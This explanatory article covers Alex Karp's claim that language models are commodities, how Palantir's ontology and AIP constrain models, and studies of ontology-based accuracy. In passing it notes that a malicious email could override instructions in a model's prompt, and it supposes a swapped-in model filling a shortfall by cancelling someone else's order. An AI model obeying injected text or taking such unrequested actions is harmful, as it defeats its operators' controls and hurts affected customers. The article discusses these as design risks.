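# Palantir's ontology and Alex Karp's claim that large language models are commodities

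## What Karp says about language models and where value lies

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells governments and businesses software for combining their scattered data and acting on it. Alex Karp, Peter Thiel, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings founded it in 2003, according to MarketBeat (2025). Karp, the chief executive, speaks on the quarterly results calls alongside Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, and Ryan Taylor, the chief revenue and legal officer, and the three do not always make the same argument.

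Palantir's main data platform is Foundry. Customers use it to build what Palantir calls an ontology, a working description of their organisation in software. The ontology covers the things the organisation tracks (orders, aircraft, patients), how they relate, what changes a person or program may make to them, and who may see or do what. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), launched in 2023, connects large language models to the ontology. A large language model ("model" for short) is a system trained on text that produces text, code and requests to use software tools. The US military uses another Palantir platform, the Maven Smart System, for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir doesn't develop large language models itself. According to The Information, it makes its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI.

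Karp says those other companies' models are commodities. A commodity is a product that buyers consider interchangeable from one supplier to the next, so suppliers compete mainly on price. Wheat is the usual example. A miller can't do without it but won't pay one farm more than another for the same grade. Calling models commodities is therefore a claim about who profits from them, and they can still be extremely useful.

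### How the claim took shape

Sankar seems to have made the commodity argument before Karp did. On 8 May 2023, in Palantir's *PLTR Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Sankar told investors that models had gone within months from cutting-edge to "quickly being commoditized". Sankar was referring only to models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 class, which OpenAI had already overtaken with GPT-4, and said anyone could build one "in a few days with a few hundred dollars". That understated the cost, because the cheap projects of that spring mostly adapted a model that somebody else had paid to train. Sankar said proprietary models still had "a slight quality edge" but were losing it, and that lasting value was more likely to come from "the application and workflow layer", meaning the software in which people do their work.

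On the same call, Karp said that without an ontology, which he acknowledged other people call a knowledge graph, "you will just not be able to use this technology".

A year later, Sankar and Karp divided the argument in much the same way. In Palantir's *PLTR Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), Sankar said that the forecast of commoditisation had "really borne out", and pointed to Meta's release of a Llama 3 model. Llama 3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. Karp said on the same call that "to actually make AI work, you need an ontology", and that nobody else had one. The next quarter, in Palantir's *PLTR Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), he listed as one of the company's bold claims that models "will not work without foundational software".

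Karp appears to have started using the word "commodity" for large language models on 4 November 2024. In Palantir's *PLTR Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), he complained that experts took "the commodity i.e. the LLM" for the valuable part, when "how you manage the commodity is the actual value". Taylor, on the same call, spoke of "the commoditization of cognition". Sankar gave the fullest version of the argument, saying that open and closed models were converging and the price of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) was "dropping like a rock", so the value lay in applications and workflows.

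Then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a strong and cheap open-weight model. Constellation Research's *Palantir CTO* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Sankar cited R1 as a sign that models were commoditising, but warned investors not to dismiss the engineering as copying. On 5 May, in Palantir's *PLTR Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Karp linked commoditisation to Palantir's ontology. He said people increasingly recognised that "large language models were commodities", and that their value "becomes only realizable in the context of our ontology on top of Foundry".

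That summer, Palantir emphasized what models got wrong. Taylor called them "at best a jagged intelligence" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Palantir CEO warns of America's AI 'danger zone'*), meaning that a model may beat people at one problem and then make a catastrophic mistake that no person would make. Taylor added that "LLMs simply don't work in the real world without Palantir", a much bigger claim that jaggedness alone can't support. In September Karp told Palantir's AI conference that Silicon Valley had gone wrong "in overhyping LLMs", but he wasn't dismissing them. He called a model "a raw material that has to be processed" and said the processing "will change America and change the world" (Albergotti, 2025, *Palantir CEO*).

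### The turn against the labs

In February 2026 Karp told investors that Palantir had named the trend "commodity cognition" well before others repeated it (Fortune, 2026). The claim holds up reasonably well, since Taylor had used nearly the same phrase fifteen months earlier.

By then Palantir's criticism was shifting from the models to what companies spend on them. Suppliers charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and some companies had begun pushing staff to use as many as possible. The Executive Brief's *Alex Karp calls tokenmaxxing "porn addiction" and warns businesses about "commodity cognition"* covers Karp's attack on this practice at a Palantir customer event in June. It reports that Sankar said "More tokens means more slop" on the previous month's results call, and argued that companies buying more commodity cognition need a system that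 keeps it from doing economic harm. At the event, Karp took the fairly moderate position that models enhance a complicated process such as running a supply chain but do not replace it.

Karp was less moderate in the CNBC interview of 1 July. According to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, he attacked the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, for twenty minutes. He said that chief executives were privately reporting "no value" from their AI tools and that the labs charged too much. He also objected that the labs described their models as dangerous without making clear how they would protect customers' intellectual property. In the same interview, he called Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, a "historic figure".

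A month later, intellectual property had become Karp's main complaint. In a letter to shareholders of 3 August, which The Next Web's *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp* examines critically, Karp found "Marxist overtones and undertones" in Palantir's business and accused the labs of intending, knowingly or not, "to capture the means of production of their purported partners". Karp wrote that customers had declined to become "vassal states of the language labs", a phrase that Constellation Research's *Palantir's Q2 shines, CEO Karp says it's benefiting from LLM economics revolt* highlights. Constellation Research's *Palantir* quotes Karp telling companies on that day's call that they were paying for the labs' right "to migrate your IP, your know-how, your expertise to their model". Karp said the labs would then build a competitor that needed neither the customer's business nor its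 people.

Palantir offered "sovereign AI" as the remedy. In practice, a customer takes an open-weight model, such as one of Nvidia's Nemotron series, trains it further on the customer's own work and keeps control of the result, all within AIP. "Demand for AI sovereignty has now been unleashed", Karp said in the earnings release, which SiliconANGLE quoted.

### Taking the argument apart

"Models are commodities" bundles together at least three claims, and each could be true without the others.

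One claim is that models are interchangeable. The test is to swap one model for another inside the same software and see whether the work suffers. Some statements by Palantir's executives count against the claim. In the November 2024 call, Karp explained why a chatbot ranking is a poor guide to battlefield targeting and said there are "places you would use certain models, but not others". In August 2026 Sankar said that within 24 hours of bringing in Nemotron Ultra, Palantir had found five production tasks on which it beat frontier models. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many tasks Palantir tried. If it holds, the choice of model matters a good deal from task to task, which is why Sankar urges customers to build their own benchmarks to see which model suits them. The pitch for sovereign AI weakens the claim further, because a model that a company has trained on its own know-how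 is far from a commodity. These statements still leave room for a weaker claim, that for most jobs several models are good enough to start from, which may be all a buyer needs.

Another is that the price of a model is falling towards what it costs to run. Sankar's evidence is that inference keeps getting cheaper. That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the commodity claim depends on labs' percentage margins shrinking. If a lab's costs and prices both fall by nine-tenths, its percentage margin stays the same.

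The claim that the profit goes to whoever integrates the models doesn't follow from the models being cheap and interchangeable. When an input gets cheap, the gain can go to customers or chipmakers, or many integrators can compete it away. Integrators keep it only if integration is scarce, as Palantir says it is. In 2023 Karp said building an ontology would take three years for a company that already knew how, and Sankar argued in Palantir's *PLTR Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that value would go "to the people who own the workflow". An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Palantir US enterprise demand surges as Q4, 2025 outlook strong* was less sure, saying that Palantir was then growing more slowly than the cloud providers because companies were buying computing power to do the job themselves faster than Palantir could win them over.

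Karp's older claim, that a model needs an ontology to be useful at all, is separate from his claim that models are commodities. If a single lab had the only good model, companies might still need an ontology to use it, and the lab could charge them whatever it liked. If instead fifty identical models were sold at cost and worked perfectly well with an ordinary database and a few tools, models would be commodities and Palantir would be in trouble. So evidence that an ontology makes models more accurate doesn't show who will earn the money, nor does a price war among labs show whether models need ontologies. Even if a model does need an ontology, it doesn't follow that it needs Palantir, though Taylor's line of August 2025 moves from the first claim to the second in one sentence. Karp's remark about knowledge graphs suggests that other people build something at least similar.

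### Can a commodity be overpriced?

The problem with the 2026 version is that if models are interchangeable, it is unclear how the labs can be charging too much. Sellers of a commodity such as wheat can't overcharge for long, because buyers go to another seller.

Part of the answer is that the complaint is mostly about quantity. The price of a token can fall while the bill goes up, because companies now run agents, programs in which a model works through many steps on its own and uses a great many tokens. Taylor's complaint in August, quoted by Channel Dive, was about "token meters spinning endlessly" with no link to value. It's also possible that buyers were slow to switch models and are now doing so, as customers do when they think a commodity costs too much. Axios reported that Coinbase had held its AI costs flat with Chinese open-weight models, that the start-up Cursor had built its latest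 model on one, and that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek.

The charge that labs absorb their customers' knowledge seems to follow from Karp's claim that language models are commodities. A lab that expects thin margins on tokens has a strong reason to move into applications, where Palantir says the profit is, and to do that it needs to know how its customers work.

But it turns "models are commodities" into a forecast about where the labs are heading, and makes the labs serious rivals for the integrator's profit. Axios already describes Palantir as competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI. And if customers' know-how does flow into the models, the lab with the best customers should end up with the best model, which would then no longer be a commodity. Karp could answer that every lab will absorb much the same know-how. In that case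 the models would stay alike, but customers would become interchangeable because the models would contain what had set them apart.

### Do the labs learn from their customers?

The simplest reply to Karp is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published commercial terms, by default, bar them from training models on business customers' inputs or outputs. A lab that did so anyway would be in breach of contract, and its customers could sue.

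The data may also be worth less than Karp implies. A log of prompts records what an insurer's staff asked and what the model answered, but usually not whether a claim turned out to be fraudulent or why an underwriter ignored the model's advice. Even a perfect record of how an insurer prices risk would not give a lab the insurer's licence, capital or policyholders.

Neither reply fully answers the worry. A lab that promises not to train on customers' documents can still notice which tasks customers pay most for and build a product to do them. Engineers a lab sends to work in a customer's offices will learn things there, whatever happens to the data. And in programming, where tests quickly show whether the code works, usage records are probably worth more than in insurance.

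Palantir learns from its customers too. On the call for the second quarter of 2024, Sankar described engineers on factory floors and in foxholes who learned alongside customers what works and what doesn't, then built the lessons into Palantir's software. He called this the secret of Palantir. Palantir could say that it sells tools and has no wish to become an insurer, but most of what the labs sell is tools as well. The concern about sovereignty also applies to Palantir, since a company that escapes its dependence on a lab by building everything in AIP now depends on Palantir. The Stack reported in its coverage of the August letter that several European countries had moved to drop Palantir from public contracts over sovereignty concerns.

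Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Cheaper models leave more of a customer's budget for Palantir, and Karp made most of these remarks to investors or customers. By Albergotti's numbers, investors valued Palantir at $363 billion by September 2025, more than five times its value a year earlier, and they need the integrator to keep the profit. Nvidia, whose open models Palantir now promotes, sells the chips they run on. The labs want customers to believe that the best model is worth paying for. The executives in a July 2026 Fortune headline, who warned that companies give away too much to AI labs, came from Big Tech, which sells its own AI services.

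## How the ontology connects a language model to data and actions

Most organisations keep their records in separate systems that describe the same things differently. The sales system might identify a customer by an account number and the warehouse system by a delivery address. A language model with access to both would have to guess that the two records refer to the same customer. An ontology links them in advance and also limits what the model can change.

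### Objects, actions and logic

Engineers build an ontology by connecting the source systems and tidying their data, which rarely arrive clean, according to Palantir's *Platform overview*. They then map the tables to objects. A row in a table of plants becomes a plant object, the columns become properties such as location and stock, and links connect the plant to the orders it fills. Palantir's *The Ontology system* gives patients, nurse schedules and beds as examples of a hospital's objects.

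Palantir calls the objects nouns and the actions verbs. An action is a defined change, such as moving a delivery date. Palantir's *Rules* explains that an action can create, modify or delete objects and links, and send a request to an outside system. These requests return changes to the software that runs the business. In *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, describes a fictional maker of medical equipment that loses a supplier. When its staff approve a plan to reallocate materials, the plan updates the warehouse system, three business-management systems and a production planner, each in the format it accepts.

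Logic is whatever works out which action to take. It can be a fixed rule, a statistical forecast, an optimiser or a function that calls a language model. An action can take its inputs from a person, a formula or a model.

Security controls limit what data users can see and what actions they can take. A warehouse worker might see only one region's stock and be allowed to simulate a reallocation but not order one. An AI agent gets its permissions from either the person using it or the project it belongs to.

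### Is it a semantic layer?

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. Computer scientists borrowed the word for a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate, written so that a program can reason over it. Biologists, for example, use one to describe what genes do. Businesses use a related tool called a semantic layer, which translates database columns into business terms so that two reports on "revenue" use the same definition.

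These older tools mostly describe things, while Palantir's ontology also includes the means of changing them. Palantir therefore insists that its ontology is not a semantic layer, but it would be more accurate to say that the ontology contains one and adds to it. A leaflet from Palantir (2023) listed a "semantic layer" as one of the ontology's three layers, along with a "kinetic" layer for actions and a "dynamic" layer for simulations.

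### What happens to a request

Suppose a planner asks a model to arrange a delivery through a workflow built in AIP Logic, Palantir's tool for combining model calls with ordinary program steps. The model can't open the database itself. According to Palantir's *Blocks*, it can only ask to use a tool, which AIP Logic then runs within the planner's permissions.

The model first queries the ontology for the objects it needs. It can query only the object types chosen by whoever built the workflow, and the software returns the matching records that the planner is allowed to see. For a calculation, the model can call a deterministic function, which is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. Such functions are useful even though current models are good at arithmetic, because people can inspect and test a function in a way that they can't inspect a model's reasoning.

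The model then proposes an action and fills in the details. The software checks these against the action's submission criteria, the conditions for running it. In the example from Palantir's *Submission criteria*, only a flight controller can change the aircraft assigned to a flight, and only to one still in operation. An action that passes can run automatically or wait for the user to confirm it, according to Palantir's *Tools*. If the builder has turned on the action log, the software records who made the change, when, and to which objects.

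### An invented example: 500 units

In a hypothetical example, a customer orders 500 units. The ontology shows 320 at plant A and 260 at plant B, and company policy requires each plant to keep 50 in reserve. So plant A can ship 270 and plant B can ship 210, for a total of 480.

The model looks up both plants and proposes 270 from A and 230 from B. That adds up to 500 but would leave B with only 30, so the software rejects it. The builder would probably have to write the reserve rule as a function, because it needs a subtraction first and each condition in the submission criteria only compares two values. *Propagate Action Errors to Frontend*, a thread on Palantir's developer forum, includes a similar function that rejects any aircraft with a capacity below 100.

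In this workflow, the error message goes back to the model. The model calls a function to work out how much each plant can spare, then proposes shipping 480 units from stock and making 20 more. Making new units costs money and delays part of the order, so the company requires a person to approve it. Once the planner approves, the software creates the shipments and the production order.

Now suppose that B's record is out of date and the plant holds only 160 units. The 480-unit plan still passes every check, and the planner, who sees the same wrong figure, still approves it. The driver sent to collect 210 units from B will find only 160, and B is supposed to keep 50 of them. B can therefore spare only 110, so the company can ship 380 units from stock, 100 fewer than planned.

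Someone at the warehouse may have miscounted, which no software could detect from the records alone. But the ontology can also cause the problem. According to Palantir's *How user edits are applied*, a user's edit to a property overrides any later update from the source system by default. If someone set B's stock to 260 by hand last month, the warehouse system could report 160 every night and the ontology would still show 260. Builders can choose to keep the most recent value instead if the source data include a timestamp, and they almost certainly should for stock levels.

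Two orders can also conflict, because Palantir's current storage system doesn't guarantee that every record an action reads will stay the same while the action runs. If the action checks B's stock without changing it, another order could claim the same units at the same moment, and both orders could pass. The previous system checked more records, but it also blocked actions because of unrelated changes.

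### What the software enforces

The software controls access, the validity of actions, approval and logging, whatever the model produces. This is safer than writing "always keep 50 units in reserve" in the model's instructions, because the model might ignore them or a malicious email might override them. If the rule is built into the action, the software blocks a shipment of 230 units from B even if the model proposes it repeatedly.

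Each of these controls has gaps, though. Row and column restrictions limit what the model can read for a user, but not what it then writes. If a manager can see a customer's credit limit and the model copies it into a delivery note, warehouse staff could read it there. Builders can prevent this with mandatory controls, which stay attached to data as it moves through the system, according to Palantir's *Access control propagation*. Palantir's *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* also points out that agents running under their own identity don't automatically have the same limits as the person using them.

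Customers can turn off the approval requirement. In Krishnaswamy's example, by default the AI can only prepare actions for a person to review, but the company can let processes it trusts run without review. Companies will be tempted to do this after a planner has approved many sensible plans in a row.

According to Palantir's *Action log*, the log records only successful submissions and omits edits made outside actions. The model's failed attempt to draw on B's reserve wouldn't appear in it. Palantir tracks failures separately, so an auditor would have to check those records to see how often the model tried to break the rule.

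### What still depends on the model

The model still has to interpret the request correctly. If the customer wrote "500 units, or 400 if you can get them here by Friday", the model has to account for the second half. It also has to pick the right product from several with similar names. The model selects which tools to call and how often, so even a perfectly reliable function helps only if the model calls it.

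The model also has to recommend one of the actions the rules permit. The 480-unit plan takes both plants down to their reserves. If a hospital usually places an urgent order on Thursdays, it might be better to send this customer 400 units now and the rest next week, which the rules also allow.

Builders can leave less to the model by using AIP Logic to run functions and actions as fixed steps. The model could then read the customer's email and extract the product and quantity, and ordinary code would do the rest. This is probably the better design for a task this simple, but it would handle unexpected requests badly, and those are a large part of the reason to use a language model.

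### Swapping one model for another

Since the permissions, rules and functions sit outside the model, a customer can change the model without rebuilding them. Builders choose a model from a menu, can use different models for different steps, and can replace a model in many functions at once. For custom code, Palantir's *Model deprecation* shows that switching models means changing one line in the newer programming interface, while the older one requires an edit everywhere the code calls the model. Customers have to switch from time to time because suppliers retire old models, and any workflow that still depends on a retired model stops working.

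Customers can't use every model in AIP, though Palantir calls it "model-agnostic". Palantir's list of supported models includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2, but availability depends on the customer's region and security requirements. Features also vary. For example, the version of Grok 4.6 that Palantir offers through Amazon can call tools but doesn't support a feature that makes output follow a set structure.

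None of Anthropic's Claude Fable models is on the list. A customer on Palantir's developer forum asked whether the reason was Anthropic's requirement to retain Fable 5 data for 30 days. It may well be, since Palantir promises in its *AIP architecture* that outside providers retain none of the data it sends them.

After switching models, the customer needs to test everything that depended on the old model's judgement. In the 500-unit example, that means checking whether the new model reads customers' emails correctly, calls the stock function, fills in the action properly and responds sensibly when the software rejects a plan. One successful run isn't enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. Palantir's testing tool, AIP Evals, compares models on a customer's own test cases and shows how much results vary between runs. Builders can also try a workflow safely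 in AIP Logic, where a test run shows the proposed edits without applying them, according to Palantir's *Getting started*.

After switching models, the customer may need to check whether it has enough rules, though it doesn't need to recheck that the reserve rule subtracts correctly. The new model might find the missing 20 units by cancelling somebody else's order, and nobody may have written a rule against that if the old model never tried it.

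### Training a model on the customer's own work

An off-the-shelf model knows little about a company beyond what its instructions and the ontology provide. Palantir's sovereign AI is meant to build some of that knowledge into the model. Palantir announced the Nemotron version on 29 June 2026, mainly for US government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The software records what users do and how models work through their tasks, then uses these records to fine-tune the model, or train it further on narrower examples. The customer can run the fine-tuned model on machines disconnected from outside networks, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*.

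In "fine-tuning on the ontology", the model learns from both the description of objects and links and the record of work done through the ontology. The record is probably more valuable. It can tie a request to the data people saw, the decision they made and what happened next. If planners keep rejecting plans that drain plant B at the end of the month, a model could learn to avoid such plans without anyone writing a rule. Karp told investors in August that models fine-tuned this way outperform frontier models, though Constellation Research quotes no figures for this claim.

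Fine-tuning doesn't strengthen any of the software's checks, and it wouldn't correct B's record. Stock changes too often for a model to memorise, so the model would still have to look it up. Training could even make things worse if the planner approved the 480-unit plan and nobody recorded that B came up short, because the plan would go into the training data as a good decision.

Permissions are also harder to apply to a trained model than to a database. The software can hide a column of credit limits from warehouse staff, but not part of what a model has learned. A model trained on managers' work might therefore reveal something to people who shouldn't know it. Palantir lists "explicit data authorization" among the features of the offer, which presumably lets customers keep sensitive records out of training. Training separate models for groups with very different access would be safest,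 but it would cost more.

A fine-tuned model is also harder to replace. When a better open-weight model comes out, the customer can reuse its training data and tests but has to repeat the training.

### What an ontology costs

Estimates of how long an ontology takes to build vary widely, even within Palantir. Krishnaswamy says that customers at its training events get results "in a matter of hours", whereas in 2023 Karp spoke of three years. They are probably talking about projects of different sizes. One workflow might need a handful of objects, while the manufacturer in Palantir's own example draws on hundreds of data sources. For each source, someone has to decide what the fields mean and which system to rely on when two disagree. Palantir now offers AI agents that should make building an ontology cheaper, but they can't settle a disagreement between sales and finance over what counts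 as a completed order.

Someone also has to update the ontology when the company opens a plant, replaces its warehouse software or raises the reserve from 50 units to 80. An outdated ontology could be worse than none, because people tend to trust a plan that has passed every check.

Palantir also charges for use. Under the standard rates in *Compute usage with AIP Logic*, each model step costs 4 compute-seconds, Palantir's unit of computing work, and each tool call costs another 8. The 500-unit order involved one model step and four tool calls (a query, a function and two proposed actions), so it would cost 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 compute-seconds. Tokens and the tools' own computing are extra, and large customers may have different terms. Charging for use makes Taylor's complaint about endlessly spinning token meters a bit awkward.

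Dependence on Palantir is the hardest drawback to quantify. Customers keep their source systems, and Palantir promises data portability as part of the Nemotron offer. But the actions, permissions and links between objects are written for Palantir's software, so a customer that left would have to rebuild much of that elsewhere. Switching to another ontology supplier is therefore harder than changing the model, which may take one line of code.

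## Does an ontology make a model more accurate and easier to control?

It would be fairly easy to test Taylor's claim that language models don't work in the real world without Palantir. A tester could give a model the same questions with and without Palantir's ontology and count the right answers. None of the experiments below did this. They tested the general idea in other systems, mostly by asking a model questions about an organisation's data. Most of the researchers had built the system that performed better or worked for a company that sells something like it, which is a reason to look closely at what each experiment compared.

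### From 2023 to 2026

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurer's claims and policies. In one version, GPT-4 was given the definitions of 13 database tables and wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language. In the other, it was given an ontology of the insurance business and wrote its query in the ontology's terms, and software translated the query into SQL using mappings prepared in advance. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly from the tables and 54.2% through the ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, it answered none correctly from the tables and more than a third correctly through the ontology.

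That is a big difference, but with the ontology, GPT-4 didn't have to work out how the tables fit together, because somebody had already decided that. The test therefore partly measured how well GPT-4 could do this on its own, and newer models are much better at it.

Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the questions 20 times each in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. With this layer, the model only picks from a list of defined measures and categories, and ordinary code writes the SQL.

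| Test | Model writes SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three extra tables | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, with three extra tables | 84.1% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the layer's advantage fell from about 28 percentage points to 8. But these averages include three questions, out of 11, that the layer could not express. On the other eight, both new models scored 100% with the layer, while Sonnet got 62.5% and Codex 51.2% without it. On those three, the models always failed with the layer and did much better writing their own SQL.

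Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model design three extra tables that joined some of the originals, which let the layer handle every question. The new tables also raised Sonnet's accuracy at writing SQL from 64.5% to 90.0%, a much bigger improvement than the layer then added. A company with messy data might get most of the benefit just from tidying its tables.

According to Ganz and Perigaud, when a model writing its own SQL fails, it tends to return a plausible wrong number, while the layer returns an error message. This difference matters a lot if the number is going to an auditor. The layer can still return a wrong number, though, if the model picks the wrong measure. Using the layer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on questions that most of the other models answered perfectly.

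Building such a layer may also take much less time than the three years Karp once estimated for an ontology, at least for a small database. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) got all 220 runs right using a description that software derived from the tables and their contents. The post appeared on the blog of Bodo, which develops PyDough. The method makes about eleven model calls per question and compares three candidate queries, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. A perfect score on 11 questions that have been public since 2023 is also weak evidence about a company with thousands of tables.

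### Information or structure?

An ontology gives a model facts about the business that the database doesn't contain, along with a structure for using them. The facts seem to account for much of the benefit.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retailer's data. The models saw either the table definitions alone or the definitions plus a short plain-text guide by an analyst. The guide explained, for example, that "sales" means online sales unless the question specifies otherwise, and that the stock table holds daily counts. Without the guide, models often added up the daily counts and reported about a thousand times too much stock. The guide raised all three models' accuracy to about 68%, from between 45.5% and 50.5%.

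Nothing forced the models to follow the guide, which is the kind of document a data team might write for a new colleague. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another supplier of semantic layers, so plain text's strong performance is striking, though almost a third of the answers were still wrong. The models had one attempt each and couldn't run a query to check it, so an agent with tools would probably score higher.

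More intelligence won't necessarily close this kind of gap, because people have it too. Even a clever analyst can't tell from table definitions alone that "sales" means online sales. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD, a 2023 benchmark in which one-sentence hints about the data raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' accuracy from 72.4% to 93.0%.

If an ontology helps a model mainly through the information it contains, plain text with the same information might work as well, and in one experiment it did. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 50 tasks in finance, insurance and healthcare, some of them about Vietnamese rules. The same model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.58 with no background material, 0.77 with the ontology from Tuan's own platform and 0.83 with plain paragraphs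 taken from the same source. The difference between the paragraphs and the ontology wasn't statistically significant.

The ontology helped most where the model's own knowledge was weakest, adding 0.29 to its score in Vietnamese banking, compared with an average of 0.12 in the three English-language industries. Tuan and Sanyal found the same pattern with two other models. But the ontology sometimes lowered scores. On a task about payment-card security rules, Claude scored 1.00 without it and 0.42 with it, perhaps because the added material crowded out information from its training. Tuan and Sanyal took the correct answers from the same ontologies, so all these scores measure agreement with the ontology, which may itself be wrong.

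*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) also found that more material isn't always better. The share of answers that were correct or close to it rose from 9% with table definitions alone to 48% with a full knowledge graph, but adding domain knowledge records, one of the graph's components, lowered the score.

Structure seems to matter more when an answer has to be complete. *UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared China Unicom's ontology-based agent with a system that searched business documents for relevant passages. On 40 real questions from the company, the agent got 38 right and the document system got 29. Eleven of the questions required comparing provinces, and the agent got all 11 right while the document system got seven. A search can find the right figures and still miss a province. Tuan and Sanyal's model didn't have that problem because they chose the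 paragraphs by hand and gave it all of them.

### What AgentOnto tested

The best evidence that software should enforce an ontology, and not just show it to the model, comes from *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that builds an ontology from a database, business documents and worked examples. When a request arrives, the model drafts a plan that refers to the ontology's entities and measures. The system turns the plan into a database query only after checking that the plan uses defined terms, follows the rules for each measure and can reach the data it needs. The system can also ask for clarification, or decline a request that the data can't support.

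Pan and colleagues tested AgentOnto on 606 requests about two public data collections, one of countries' development indicators and the other of US air-quality measurements. Every method used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra. AgentOnto averaged 87.5% across the two collections. The next-best method, DIN-SQL, which writes SQL in several stages, averaged 55.0%.

Part of that gap comes from 150 of the 606 requests, which were too vague or asked for something the data couldn't provide. On those, a method got credit only if it asked for clarification or declined. DIN-SQL returned a result for about 98% of all requests, so it was bound to fail nearly all of the 150. If its 338 correct responses all came from the other 456 requests, it got about 74% of those right, compared with 56% overall. Declining requests that can't be answered is valuable, but a company might get some of that benefit by telling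 the model that writes its SQL that it may decline.

Another comparison by Pan and colleagues is more informative because both versions had the same ontology and could decline to answer. With only the ontology to read, the model scored 51.4%, slightly worse than DIN-SQL. It scored 95.9% with AgentOnto's planning and checks, and the share of returned results that were wrong fell from 50.9% to 5.5%.

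How the software used the ontology mattered far more than whether the model could read it, so the gap between 87.5% and 55.0% doesn't show that having an ontology is enough. This supports Palantir's decision to build rules into actions instead of relying on instructions. But it doesn't show that a company needs a full ontology to get these results, because none of the rivals combined equally strict checks with a simpler description of the data.

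The quality of the ontology also mattered, because a check against a wrong definition can approve a wrong answer. AgentOnto averaged about 69% with its first draft. It reached the 87.5% after correcting that draft by practising on tasks it set itself, and the 95.9% with a fixed ontology that it didn't have to build.

An explicit ontology also makes it easier to fix mistakes permanently. Pan and colleagues fed in 22 confirmed corrections, then tested 29 requests whose answers should change, 29 related requests and 29 whose answers should stay the same. AgentOnto got all of them right. Giving the model the corrections as text fixed about 90% of the wrong answers but made about 10% of the right answers wrong. The model was also erratic without any update, and failed to reproduce seven of 29 answers it had previously got right.

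Other researchers need to repeat these results, because Pan and colleagues prepared the documents and requests for their own system and used a sister model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to build the reference material.

### Will better models still need one?

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for shared stores of business knowledge. It uses Foundry's ontology as an example but doesn't assess how well the ontology works, and it reports no experiments. It concedes that a strong model given the same raw records may answer a single question as well as one that uses such a store. The main benefits it expects are that many applications can reuse the knowledge, each request can cost less, auditors can see what a decision relied on, and a company can keep the knowledge when it replaces its model.

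They also propose the comparison that would settle the question. Two agents would use the same model, with the same budget of tokens and tool calls, but one would get the processed knowledge and the other would get the raw records, search and the ability to run code. AgentOnto comes closest to this, because one of the systems it was tested against, Vanna, was an agent with database tools. Vanna scored 43.4%, but it answered almost every request, including the vague ones. GPT-5.6 is also already a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, which AIP offers.

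The advantage of an ontology will probably keep shrinking on problems that a model can solve by looking at the data, such as how to join two tables. It should last longer for conventions that people know but haven't written down. A strong agent could ask the finance team what "sales" means, but saving the answer for reuse would be the start of building an ontology.

This supports a modest version of Karp's argument, that models do better with a good description of the business and better still when software enforces that description. Taylor's version is much too strong. Sonnet 4.6 got 90% of the insurance answers right by writing its own SQL over tidier tables, without a semantic layer or Palantir.

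### Who could see what in NGC2

Questions about databases don't test control very well, because control depends on how a system behaves when many people and programs share it. The US Army had trouble with such control in its prototype of NGC2 (Next Generation Command and Control), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won the contract, worth about $100 million, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners.

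On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system didn't log what they did. The platform also ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't assessed, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code.

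Palantir advertises these controls, so it matters which parts of NGC2 were Palantir's. In the first live-fire exercise, the targeting process ran on Anduril's Lattice Mesh and Palantir's Target Workbench, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. A Palantir spokesperson said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That is compatible with the memo, in which Chiulli faulted the combined platform and the applications on it. But it's only partly reassuring, because Palantir's software can restrict only what passes through it. Its restrictions are of little use if another application offers a second route to the same files. A language model connected to such a system could have had the same open access as its users.

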